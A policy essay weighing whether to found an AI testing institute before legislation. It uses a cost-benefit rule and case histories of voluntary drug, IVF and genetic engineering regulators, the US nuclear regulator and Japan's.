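The internet is a good example of entrenchment, but a weaker argument for a testing body. By the report's own account, researchers had identified the weaknesses long before the worm, but nobody had the authority or the will to fix them. An institute that published careful reports on internet security in 1980 might have changed nothing. The example supports founding a body early if somebody will act on what it finds.

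### A rule for deciding

A government can weigh the two courses by comparing the harm an early body would avert with what it would cost. It should found the body first if

Δ*P* × *H* > *rT* + *pR*

*T* is the gap, the period when an early body would be working and a late one would not. Δ*P* is how much the early body lowers the probability of a serious harm during the gap, and *H* is the size of that harm in money. The yearly running cost is *r*, the chance that the eventual law forces a redesign of the body is *p*, and the cost of that redesign is *R*.

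The following values are illustrative. A bill takes 30 months to pass, and building a team takes 12. A body founded today is working at month 12, while one that waits for the law starts hiring at month 30 and is working at month 42, 30 months later. Running the early body during that gap costs an extra £165m, at £66m a year. A 50% chance of a £40m redesign adds an expected £20m, for a total of £185m. If the harm the body is meant to prevent would cost £20bn, the early body must lower the probability of that harm during the gap by about 0.93 percentage points to pay for itself.

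The table varies the size of the harm and the length of the bill. Each entry is the reduction in the probability of harm, in percentage points, at which founding the body before the law breaks even.

| Size of the harm | Bill takes 12 months | Bill takes 30 months | Bill takes 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2bn | 4.3 | 9.3 | 17.5 |
| £20bn | 0.43 | 0.93 | 1.75 |
| £200bn | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

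The size of the harm matters most. A slower bill raises the total reduction needed, but it also gives the early body longer to achieve it. For a £20bn harm, the reduction needed per year of the gap stays close to 0.4 points in all three columns. Having to rebuild the body later makes little difference, although people often give it as a reason to wait. Even if a redesign were certain and cost twice as much, the 0.93 would rise only to about 1.2.

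A reduction of 0.93 percentage points is more plausible if the harm was likely to begin with. If the chance of harm during the gap was 10%, the body would have to prevent about a tenth of the risk, but if it was 2%, the body would have to prevent almost half, which seems implausible for a new organisation without powers.

To prevent a harm, the body has to get access to the dangerous model, find the problem, and persuade someone to act. If it has a 70% chance of access and a 50% chance at each of the other two steps, it would prevent 17.5% of harms, and would be worth founding early if the underlying risk in the gap before the law was above about 5%. If developers are less cooperative and the chance of access is 30%, the underlying risk would have to be above about 12%. Voluntary access is therefore the weakest part of the case for founding first, particularly if the developers with the most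 dangerous models are the most likely to refuse.

The rule leaves out the benefit of a better law, written by people who have seen test results. It also leaves out the possibility that the early body affects whether or when the law passes.

### How long laws take

Recent laws have taken from one year to more than five to produce usable powers. The last column of the table shows how much the computing power used to train the leading models would have grown in that time. It assumes that computing power quadruples every year, an estimate that Bommasani and colleagues take from the International Scientific Report on AI.

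| Law | Starting point | Usable powers | Time taken | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement from August 2026 | about 63 months | about 1,500 times |
| US cyber incident reporting law | Enactment, March 2022 | No settled definition of a reportable incident by June 2026 | over 51 months | over 360 times |
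| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | In force from January 2026 | 12 months | 4 times |
| California, counting from SB 1047 | Bill, February 2024 | SB 53 in force from January 2026 | 23 months | 14 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | In force from January 2027 | 22 months | 13 times |

Models' abilities don't rise in proportion to computing power, but they have also changed quickly compared with these lags. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed programming projects lasting several days among the things that models could not do on their own. By December 2026, the strongest models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That change came within 18 months, less than the 30-month gap in the example, so a body that waited for the law would start work on models quite unlike the ones the law's drafters had in mind.

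The state laws passed quickly partly because they require little. Winter and Bullock describe them as mainly transparency laws, which oblige companies to publish safety policies much like those they already published voluntarily. A law that lets officials examine an unreleased model would be more contentious, and I expect it would take longer than 12 months. The EU figure may be too pessimistic, since that act covers many other uses of AI and its rules for general-purpose models were added late.

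A law can also be passed before anyone is able to carry it out. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses an OpenAI proposal for a US federal law that would override state laws on frontier safety and require the US institute to evaluate models before release. If the institute missed a deadline, the developer could release its model anyway. The requirement would therefore bind developers only when the institute had the staff and tools to evaluate models on time.

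Khan's larger worry is that the state rules would be gone before the federal ones could work. Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, but methods for measuring some of the risks do not exist yet and would take years to develop. The cyber incident law, which Khan cites as a warning, shows how long officials can spend on a single definition. Even someone who cares mainly about the law therefore has a reason to found the body first, because the law will need an organisation that is ready to apply it.

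### Objections to founding first

The most serious objection is that a voluntary body may take the place of the law it was meant to prepare for. Ministers can cite the body as evidence that they have acted, and developers can argue that cooperation is working and compulsion is unnecessary. Legislators have limited time and may move on to problems that nobody seems to be handling.

The pattern so far fits this story. Britain has had an institute since 2023 and has shelved its frontier AI bill, and the United States has an institute but no federal frontier law. California and New York, which had no testing institutes of their own, passed laws. But there are other explanations. Congress passes few laws on any subject; Winter and Bullock count only 27 in 2023. The state laws also made an existing voluntary practice compulsory, which suggests that voluntary practice can lead to legislation. It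 may equally suggest that voluntary practice limits how much legislators ask for.

The decision rule can be used to estimate how much founding the body first would have to raise the chance of delaying the law before it stopped being worthwhile. Suppose the early body would lower the probability of the £20bn harm by 2 percentage points during the gap, which is worth £400m, or £215m after costs. Suppose also that delaying the law by two years would raise the probability by 2.4 points, a loss of £480m. Founding first then stops being worthwhile if it makes such a delay more likely by about 45 percentage points or more, which would be a very strong effect for one small institute to have on a legislature. But if the body lowers the probability by only 1 point, its net benefit is £15m, and an increase of about 3 percentage points in the chance of delay would cancel it. The main concern is therefore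 an institute that does little to reduce the harm but looks impressive enough for legislators to delay the law.

Another objection is that early habits may become hard to change. If developers get used to giving testers a few days with a restricted version of a model, they will see that as normal and resist a law that demands more. Staff may also come to value good relations with companies and fear that a legal right of access would threaten them. The body can reduce this risk by signing short agreements that expire, publishing their terms, and keeping a public record of the access it asked for and did not get. That record would also help whoever drafts the law. The objection is not decisive on financial grounds, since with a benefit of 2 points, a redesign with a 50% chance of being needed would have to cost more than £470m to outweigh founding first. However, spending money might not be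 enough to change the habits.

Some people object that a body created without a vote lacks legitimacy. Winter and Bullock discuss a version of this objection, that officials who have the means to regulate will look for reasons to do so. They answer that elected politicians should oversee the agencies closely, and that an unprepared government is likely to be more heavy-handed in an emergency. Like the democratic objection to independence, this objection matters much less for a body that tests only with consent than for one that can compel access or block a release. A legislature should authorise those powers. Until it does, regular hearings and a published budget would give legislators some control over the body.

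Finally, a minister's successor can abolish what the minister created. Winter and Bullock give the example of a rule proposed by the Biden administration, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

Abolishing a new body saves its remaining running costs, but the body will have spent its first year hiring. If a government closed the body in the example at month 24, it would have paid £132m for 12 months of work. To justify its cost, the body would have had to lower the probability by 0.66 points in that year, compared with 0.37 points a year if it had survived until month 42. The prospect of closure can also hurt recruitment beforehand, because good candidates may not want a job that could disappear after an election.

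Sunset and review clauses partly answer these objections. A sunset clause ends a body or a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. A founding decision could say that the institute will close after three years unless the legislature votes to continue it, which would force the debate that a voluntary body might help ministers avoid. But opponents could then close the institute by doing nothing. Staff would start leaving as the date approached, and a developer that disliked the testers could wait for the institute to close. A minister's sunset clause is also a weak promise, because a later minister can extend it without asking the legislature.

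A review clause requires a formal reassessment by a set date but lets the body continue in the meantime. It does less harm to recruitment but is easier to ignore. Reviews also can't repair everything. Winter and Bullock note that the EU AI Act has elaborate provisions for review and updating, yet its core definitions remain fixed in the statute.

It would probably work better to set the voluntary access agreements to expire after, say, two years, and only to review the institute itself. Before the agreements expired, the institute would have to publish what it could not test and why, and ministers would have to reply publicly with either a bill or their reasons for not introducing one. The institute would keep its staff while they decided.

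## Case histories: safety bodies that worked before they had a statute

Governments in other fields have also had to choose between acting at once and waiting for a law. In Britain, a committee reviewed new drugs from 1964 to 1971 and another body licensed fertility clinics from 1985 to 1991, both without legal powers. British and American committees oversaw the first genetic engineering experiments on similar terms. Most of the companies, doctors and scientists complied, but several of their reasons don't apply to AI developers.

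### Reviewing new drugs by agreement

Thalidomide, a sedative that some women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before its makers withdrew it in 1961. At that time, a British manufacturer could sell a new drug without having to convince any independent body that it was safe. Civil servants had been reviewing the law since 1959, but ministers had no bill ready.

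In March 1963 the government's medical advisers proposed a voluntary scheme in which drug manufacturers would send their test results to a committee of experts. The committee would advise on whether to try a drug on patients and, later, whether to sell it. The advisers thought it neither desirable nor practical for a central authority to take over the laboratory testing, so the committee would only review evidence, unlike an AI institute, which runs its own tests.

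The group's two pharmacists, John Grosset and Sir Hugh Linstead, dissented. They argued that the scheme would depend on every company's cooperation and would give the "appearance of safety without the reality". They also listed eight gaps, including that a company could win approval for one use of a drug and then recommend it to doctors for another. According to Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament, the government replied that legislation on such a complex subject would take time and that action on drug safety should not wait for it.

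Ministers created the Committee on Safety of Drugs that June, and it began full operation on 1 January 1964. The health departments paid for it. Its members were part-timers, mostly practising doctors, supported by a small full-time medical staff. The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970), a polemic in the committee's favour, put the average wait for permission to sell a drug at under three months and said no country with equally sophisticated controls was as fast. It credited the committee's informality. If the staff disliked something in a submission, they rang the company's medical director instead of waiting for the next meeting.

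The committee received 6,054 applications. It approved 4,935 and refused 254, or about 5% of those it decided. Companies withdrew or dropped another 621, and 244 were still waiting when the scheme ended. Sir Derrick Dunlop, the first chairman, considered refusals a fairly small part of the work. He thought it mattered more that the committee persuaded companies to change their plans, tone down their claims or warn doctors about side effects.

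Companies complied partly because they had all promised to. Before the committee started work, the industry's two trade associations promised that none of their members would begin a clinical trial or market a new drug without its approval. A company that kept the promise therefore had little reason to fear losing ground to a rival that ignored the committee. Dunlop recalled that after thalidomide the companies were quite glad to share responsibility for safety with an independent body, a motive close to the one Reich sees in AI developers.

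A company that broke the promise also risked losing sales, because ministers could tell doctors that it had ignored the committee's advice. The Spectator pointed out that the companies also knew open defiance would force the government to legislate. In almost eight years, the committee reported to ministers only three cases of a company selling products the committee had not approved.

So the dissenters were too pessimistic about defiance of the committee, but they were right that its control had gaps. It had little or no control over labelling, or over drugs already on sale before 1964. These included Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test that some researchers came to suspect of causing birth defects. The link is still disputed, but *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* faults the regulators' handling of the drug. The Medicines Act of 1968 did not quickly solve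 the problem of older drugs either. It applied only to new ones, and an official review of the thousands of older ones began in 1975 and finished in 1990.

The committee also struggled to learn about side effects. It gave every doctor and dentist reply-paid yellow cards for reporting them and received about 24,000 reports from 1965 to 1971, but it complained of "gross under-reporting". Companies had to submit their data to get approval, but busy doctors had no such incentive to fill in a card. An AI institute that relied on voluntary incident reports would probably have the same trouble.

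### How the drug committee got its law

The committee regarded itself as an interim arrangement. It said the lack of statutory powers had not hampered it "in any way", but still asked for legislation to make the system permanent. While in opposition, Kenneth Robinson had criticised the government for having no bill ready. He became health minister after Labour won the 1964 election and published plans for a law in 1967.

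Parliament passed the Medicines Act in less than nine months in 1968, but the government spent almost three more years on preparation and consultation before licensing began on 1 September 1971. By then the voluntary committee had been fully operating for seven years and eight months, about three times the 30-month gap between the body's founding and its law in the earlier example.

Much of the old system carried over. Dunlop became chairman of the new Medicines Commission, and ministers used the *Medicines (Committee on Safety of Medicines) Order 1970* to create a successor committee. Officials transferred the 244 unfinished applications to the new licensing system, and yellow cards are still in use. The relaxed style also continued. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, describes a cooperative relationship between the government and British manufacturers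 throughout these changes.

The statute mainly added compulsion, a formal test of whether a drug is effective as well as safe, and a permanent scientific staff in the health department. Licence fees also moved most of the cost to the companies.

But Hartley and Maynard (1982) reported that the law had delayed clinical trials, and they discussed returning to a voluntary scheme. By the time their study appeared, the government had substantially reduced the delays by exempting suitable trials from needing a certificate. The law did not bring openness either. The voluntary committee did not usually name the substances that companies submitted, according to Hansard (1972), and the Act made it an offence for officials to disclose information they obtained under it unless their duties required them to.

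### Licensing IVF before Parliament agreed on it

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in 1978. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended creating a statutory authority to license treatment and research, and banning research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation.

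*The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* finds that most of those who spoke in Parliament's debates that autumn were firmly against embryo research. In February 1985 the Commons voted by 238 to 66 to take forward a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned the research and put all IVF treatment under a minister's control. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* (2023) reports a talk by Peter Braude, one of the scientists whose work the bill threatened. Braude said the bill's opponents made long speeches until it ran out of time.

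Meanwhile the scientists and doctors had set up a licensing body themselves. The Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public research money, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985. It was meant to fill the gap until legislation arrived, according to AIM25's archive catalogue entry, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. Clinics and laboratories applied for a licence, and the authority's members normally visited them before deciding.

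The work was cheap, at £82,000 for the first year, which the two founders agreed to share (Hansard 1986). By 1990 the Department of Health was a third funder (Hansard 1990). According to the authority's 1991 report, quoted in Hansard (1991), there were 50 licensed treatment centres, of which only three ran entirely on National Health Service money and 28 were wholly private.

The MRC could refuse to fund unlicensed research, but it had no such power over private clinics, which were funded by patients' fees. Doctors there had other reasons to comply. They relied on colleagues for referrals, and a scandal at one clinic might have revived Powell's bill, which would have affected them all.

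These pressures did not work on everyone. In a debate in Hansard (1988), the Labour MP Jo Richardson welcomed the authority as a sign of responsibility among doctors, but thought its record showed that the profession was "unable to impose objective controls on some of its members". Both she and the authority wanted a statutory body.

Voluntary cooperation also limited what patients could find out. When a peer asked whether a patient could learn a licensed clinic's success rate from the authority, the minister replied that clinics supplied these figures in confidence (Hansard, 1990). A patient could learn the average, 9.1% in 1988, but that was little help in choosing between clinics. AI developers that ask testers for confidentiality put the public in a similar position.

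### What the delay gained and what it lost

The government was slow to legislate on IVF. It held a consultation in December 1986, published a white paper in November 1987 and told the Commons in 1988 that some might find the process "over-leisurely". In December 1988 the authority changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, more than six years after the Warnock report, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) took over in 1991.

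The delay may have changed the outcome. While research continued under voluntary licences, doctors at Hammersmith Hospital in London developed preimplantation genetic diagnosis, which tests embryos for inherited disease before transfer to the womb. They announced the first births during the parliamentary debates. Braude considered this a key factor in reducing hostility to research, because it gave members a benefit that was hard to vote against. If Parliament had legislated in 1985, it would probably have banned the research that led to these births.

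Opponents of embryo research could fairly complain that the organisations that licensed the research also wanted it to continue. The authority was independent of ministers but much less so of the profession. The law changed that balance. The 1987 white paper proposed that ministers appoint the members, that at least half be lay people, and that the new authority grant and revoke licences without asking ministers. It also proposed making unlicensed work a crime.

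The HFEA inherited a working system of applications and inspections, but no treatment records. In HFEA's *Regulating fertility treatment*, its chief executive says that its register of treatments and outcomes starts in 1991 and that it has nothing earlier, so adults conceived with donated sperm or eggs before then can't trace their origins through the HFEA. The Royal College kept minutes and reports of visits, but agreed in 1999 to destroy unsuccessful applications, according to AIM25. An AI institute could avoid a similar loss of records fairly easily by writing into its access agreements that test results pass to any statutory successor.

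### Two committees for genetic engineering

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking other scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. The NIH did so in October. After an international conference at Asilomar in California, it issued safety guidelines in June 1976.

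The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee relied mainly on the NIH's funding power to get its guidelines followed. An institution that took NIH grants had to follow them or risk losing the money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approvals, and the NIH later withdrew some of his funding. Local committees at universities examined most experiments, so the national committee's caseload understates how much work the system covered.

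Companies that took no federal money could choose whether to follow the guidelines. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the guidelines to everyone, but Congress passed none of them. But in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA work within its limits.

The NIH could relax the guidelines without amending a statute as the experiments proved safer than scientists had feared. But the funding condition was a poor way to get researchers to report problems. After Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, the NIH found that researchers running similar trials had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. In 2019 the NIH renamed the committee, broadened its advisory role and ended its review of individual gene therapy trials. The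 Food and Drug Administration, which had statutory powers over these trials, continued to regulate them.

In December 1976, the British government set up the publicly funded Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group on the advice of a working party under Sir Robert Williams. Its members included scientists, people from industry, and trade union representatives for laboratory workers. Research councils required their grant holders to consult the group, but this again left out work that companies paid for.

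Ministers closed that gap using powers they already had under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. From August 1978, anyone planning such experiments had to notify both the group and the workplace safety regulator, which could enforce the Act's general duties. This took 20 months, far less than the drug and IVF laws took. In 1984 a new committee under the Health and Safety Commission took over the advisory work.

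The British group's experience suggests that a government could look for an existing law that lets ministers require AI developers to notify an institute of new models, and leave stronger powers for a later act. The 1974 Act suited genetic engineering well because it covered the risks of experiments to workers and people nearby. However, few existing laws fit AI models, whose risks mostly come from what people do with them after release.

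### Which reasons for complying apply to AI

The table compares the main reasons people complied with these bodies and asks whether AI developers have similar ones.

| Reason for complying | Where it mattered | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | IVF doctors, who needed colleagues' trust and could lose their right to practise for serious misconduct | Largely absent, since engineers need no licence to build a model |
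| Funding conditions | Scientists with MRC or NIH grants | Weak, because private money pays for most frontier models |
| Purchasers' refusal | Drug companies, whose products reached patients through doctors | Possible for sales to governments and large companies, but consumers can use models directly |
| Threat of legislation | Drug companies in 1963 and fertility doctors in 1985 | Depends on the country and on who is in office |
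| Collective promise | Members of the two drug trade associations | Possible, because there are few leading developers |

Funding gave the most leverage over universities and the least over companies. That alone makes the genetic engineering committees a poor model for AI, where the leading developers are companies. The drug committee is a closer match, since it dealt with profitable firms that did their own testing and had secrets to protect.

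Drug companies promised much more than AI developers have. They agreed not to sell a drug until the committee approved it, and they waited months for an answer. AISI has no such veto over releases. The drug committee's record is therefore better evidence of what a body can achieve with a voluntary veto than of what it can achieve through voluntary testing alone.

A government could recreate some of the purchasers' leverage by refusing to buy any model that its institute had not tested. But this might have less effect than a warning to doctors did in 1965, which could destroy a new drug's market because patients usually needed a prescription to get it. A developer with a large consumer business might decide that it can do without government contracts.

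The threat of legislation was probably the strongest pressure in both the drug and IVF cases, and it was unusually credible. Drug companies faced an opposition party that wanted a statute and soon took office. Fertility doctors had seen the Commons vote by a large majority for a law much harsher than the voluntary authority's requirements. Britain has shelved its frontier AI bill, so a developer that refuses access there has less to fear.

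Most institutes also have to deal with developers based abroad. The drug committee reviewed foreign products as well as British ones, and any company that wanted to sell in Britain needed its approval. An AI developer's home government can interfere with the developer's promises to a foreign institute, as the White House did in September 2026.

### Voluntary bodies that failed or never got a law

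We can learn little from four cases about how often the approach succeeds. Even if only 47% of voluntary safety bodies succeeded, four picked at random would all have succeeded about 1 time in 20. The evidence is weaker still because bodies that lasted are more likely to be written about.

The Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, a non-statutory body, was less successful. It inspected a laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school twice and recommended both times that the work continue. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the school, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from the laboratory. The official inquiry found that the facilities fell well short of what was required, and that the head of the laboratory had not told the group about changes to the research.

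Legal powers would not have corrected the inspectors' judgement, but a duty to report changes might have prompted another visit. AI developers also change their products after testers have examined them.

Other voluntary bodies worked for years without a statute. Britain checked the safety of pesticides under a voluntary scheme from 1957 until Parliament replaced it with statutory controls in 1985. In 1997 the government set up the UK Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority to review proposals to transplant animal organs and tissue into people. It closed the authority in 2006 without giving it a statute, so an "interim" body does not always lead to a law.

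Regulation of American fertility medicine has stayed largely voluntary. Several national commissions examined reproductive technology and other frontier medical research, but none produced a formal regulatory structure. A large majority of clinics still report their success rates to the government, although the only consequence of not reporting is being named in an official report. This is some support for publishing a list of AI developers that refuse testing. However, clinics can also use their success rates to attract patients, while developers get less to advertise from a test for dangerous abilities.

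The voluntary bodies that gained legal backing had someone in power who wanted them to have it. A minister who had long favoured statutory control wrote the drug law, and repeated private members' bills kept embryo research before Parliament. Xenotransplantation had few trials and no comparable political fight, so ministers lost little by leaving its authority without a statute. Of these cases, the pesticide scheme most clearly supports the worry that a voluntary body can take the place of a law. It ran for 28 years, during which manufacturers cooperated and successive governments saw no urgent need to compel them.

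## Case histories: separating safety from promotion, and advice from enforcement

The drug and IVF committees lacked legal powers. American and Japanese nuclear regulators had such powers for years before their countries' worst reactor accidents, but both regulators began inside organisations whose job was to expand nuclear power. Reformers eventually separated them from their parent organisations, and did the same for America's transport accident investigators. In 2025 France instead merged a separate expert institute into its nuclear regulator.

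### The Atomic Energy Commission, promoter and regulator

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was legally required both to develop civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over safety regulation, people soon suggested giving the two duties to separate agencies, but a split seemed premature while there was hardly an industry to regulate.

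The conflict became serious in the late 1960s. A reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the fuel can melt if the cooling water escapes. In 1967 a task force concluded that a meltdown in one of the large new reactors might breach its containment building. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, and the AEC had very little experimental data on whether such systems worked.

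The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho to find out, but the project fell far behind, partly because of weak management and partly because the AEC moved money from safety research to the fast breeder reactor. This design makes more fuel than it uses, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called it a national priority. The agency's own regulatory staff objected to moving the money, without success.

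In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran preliminary tests on a simulated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break that caused the leak. The apparatus differed from a real reactor in so many ways that the result proved little about actual plants, but nobody had predicted it.

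The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The timing was awkward, because utilities wanted faster licensing and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim cooling rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The public hearings that followed took 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages and showed that the AEC's experts disagreed with each other.

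The final rule made only small, though important, changes to the interim one, so the regulatory staff's technical judgement may have been roughly right. The AEC still lost its credibility by hiding the evidence. This is close to what the theory of conflicting goals predicts, except that the agency suppressed a safety measurement it already had.

### What the 1974 split changed

Nixon asked Congress for a separate licensing agency during the energy crisis of 1973–74, presumably hoping it would approve plants faster. Critics of nuclear power also wanted to split the AEC, but for the opposite reason. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the NRC opened the following January. The AEC's development work went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

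The NRC kept the AEC's licensing procedures and much of its regulatory workload. The main change was that it had the final say on safety, whereas the AEC's regulatory staff had answered to commissioners who were also responsible for developing reactors.

Four years later, on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing coolant and cut the emergency cooling water to a trickle. About half the core melted, although very little radioactivity escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the NRC, as it then stood, could not provide an acceptable level of safety. One of the NRC's own commissioners thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

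Some of the commission's examples show how a regulator can stay close to an industry after losing the duty to promote it:

- The staff could label a problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the NRC's outside advisory committee asked for more accident studies before the Three Mile Island reactor began commercial operation. The staff called the issue generic and licensed the reactor two years later.
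- The NRC had considered requiring extra instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but industry opposition delayed them. Their absence added to the confusion in the control room.
- In 1977 operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had interrupted emergency cooling in a similar way. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get colleagues to take this seriously, then went to two of the commissioners. They met a week before the accident.
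- Shortly before the accident, the plant's main inspector completed an inspection using company records and interviews, without examining any equipment.

After the accident the NRC tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site and set up an office to study operating data. Congress could have ordered all of this in 1974. It changed who made the decisions that year, but the NRC still relied largely on the companies' paperwork for information about the plants.

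### Slow licensing, and independence that a president could remove

The usual complaint about the NRC is that it is slow. The owners of the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts applied for a construction permit in 1956 and had an operating licence by 1960, while the owners of Seabrook in New Hampshire applied in 1973 and got their operating licence in 1990.

It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to an independent regulator. Seabrook was more than six times as powerful, and licensing times had already been growing under the AEC. Massachusetts also refused to help plan evacuations around Seabrook, and the NRC had no power to make it cooperate. The NRC paused the issuing of operating licences after Three Mile Island, but from August 1980 it issued more than 40 full-power licences in nine years. It received no applications for construction permits after 1978, when rising costs and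 slower growth in electricity demand were deterring utilities.

The two-step procedure that the NRC inherited was one cause of trouble. Companies could get a construction permit without complete designs, so the full safety review came years later, after they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. The Three Mile Island commission thought this could make reviewers reluctant to order major changes. Pre-deployment evaluation of AI has the same weakness, since the developer has already paid for training, and may have told customers when to expect the model, by the time testers see the finished version.

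The NRC became more independent of the industry's promoters, but this depended partly on presidents leaving it alone. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that between early 2025 and early 2026, President Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, moved some of the NRC's authority to the Energy Department, required White House review of all its draft rules and replaced its chair. The transfer of authority partly reverses the 1974 split, because the Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional work.

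The NRC has also lost staff. American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* puts its workforce at roughly 2,800 before the departures. A commissioner told senators that by May 2026 the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). It expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from the GAO, which audits for Congress. It is also rewriting much of its rulebook. In a 2026 letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website, two senior Democrats counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision and asked to see every formal dissent by NRC staff.

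Ho Nieh, the new chair, denies that any of this compromises safety. "Independence does not mean isolation," he told an energy conference in June (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Stein, in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, argues that the NRC was never fully independent and that this is not necessarily a problem. The reforms may also be fixing real faults. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* finds real gains in efficiency, but warns that the growth of nuclear power has depended on the NRC's independence and on public confidence.

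The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) says that the NRC's independence is over. The Supreme Court exempted the Federal Reserve when it let presidents dismiss the heads of other agencies, but it based that exemption on the long history of central banks, and the NRC dates only from 1974.

It's too early to know whether American reactors have become less safe, and faster licensing is not evidence that they have. The evidence on the NRC's independence is clearer. The president gained control over its rules and leadership in about a year, even though the statute that separated it from the Energy Department is still in force.

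### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the ministry's safety and promotion posts. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission checked NISA's work, but its role was mainly advisory.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up its own inquiry, independent of the government. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* lists ten members, including a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor and a former ambassador to the United Nations. They held 900 hours of hearings and visited nuclear plants nine times.

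The commission reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and had foreseeable causes. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission described NISA's relationship with TEPCO, the plant's owner, as regulatory capture. Mother Jones' *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (2012) quotes the commission's finding that the regulators had either deliberately postponed safety measures or made decisions in their organisations' own interest.

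NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all electrical power, but NISA did not make TEPCO fix the problem. In the 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission had asked the power companies to write the justification for not preparing for a long blackout. NISA also knew about emergency measures that the NRC had ordered after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but did not pass them on. The National Diet of Japan's commission thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

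NISA's place in the ministry explains some of this. Admitting that existing plants needed expensive changes would have embarrassed the ministry and helped local residents who were suing to close them. But the Nuclear Safety Commission sat outside the ministry and behaved much the same way. It relied on the companies for technical arguments and shared their fear of lawsuits, so moving NISA out of the ministry would not have been enough. The inquiry warned that changing the names of institutions would not solve the problem. It wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to watch the new regulator, and World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* quotes the inquiry's call for an "essential transformation process".

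Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with parliament's consent. The authority is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions, and it holds most of its meetings in public. Under a "no-return rule", officials who join it from the ministries that promote nuclear power are not supposed to go back. In 2014 it absorbed a technical support organisation, which brought its staff to about 1,000.

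The new authority has been much stricter. It applied its 2013 safety standards to existing plants, so owners had to upgrade their plants and pass a new review before restarting. The first reactor restarted under these rules in August 2015, and by the end of 2024 only 14 had done so, compared with 54 in service before the accident. Court cases and local politics caused some of the delay. Japan burned more imported coal and gas in the meantime, which is a drawback of strictness and has health effects too. In November 2024 the authority formally refused a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga.

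The authority's separation from the industry ministry isn't complete. In 2022 its officials met ministry officials privately to discuss letting reactors run for more than 60 years, before the commissioners had taken up the question. The commissioners later approved the change in an unusual split vote of four to one. The industry ministry is now responsible for limits on how long a plant may operate, although the authority still inspects ageing plants.

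A ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, a private inquiry, describes another habit that can survive a reorganisation, which it calls "homework style" regulation. The authority sets tasks, the company completes them, and everyone treats a pass as a guarantee of safety. The alternative is to set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and let the company work out how to meet it. The Three Mile Island commission found the same problem in the United States, where the industry had come to equate compliance with safety. An AI institute with a fixed set of tests could easily create the same habit among developers.

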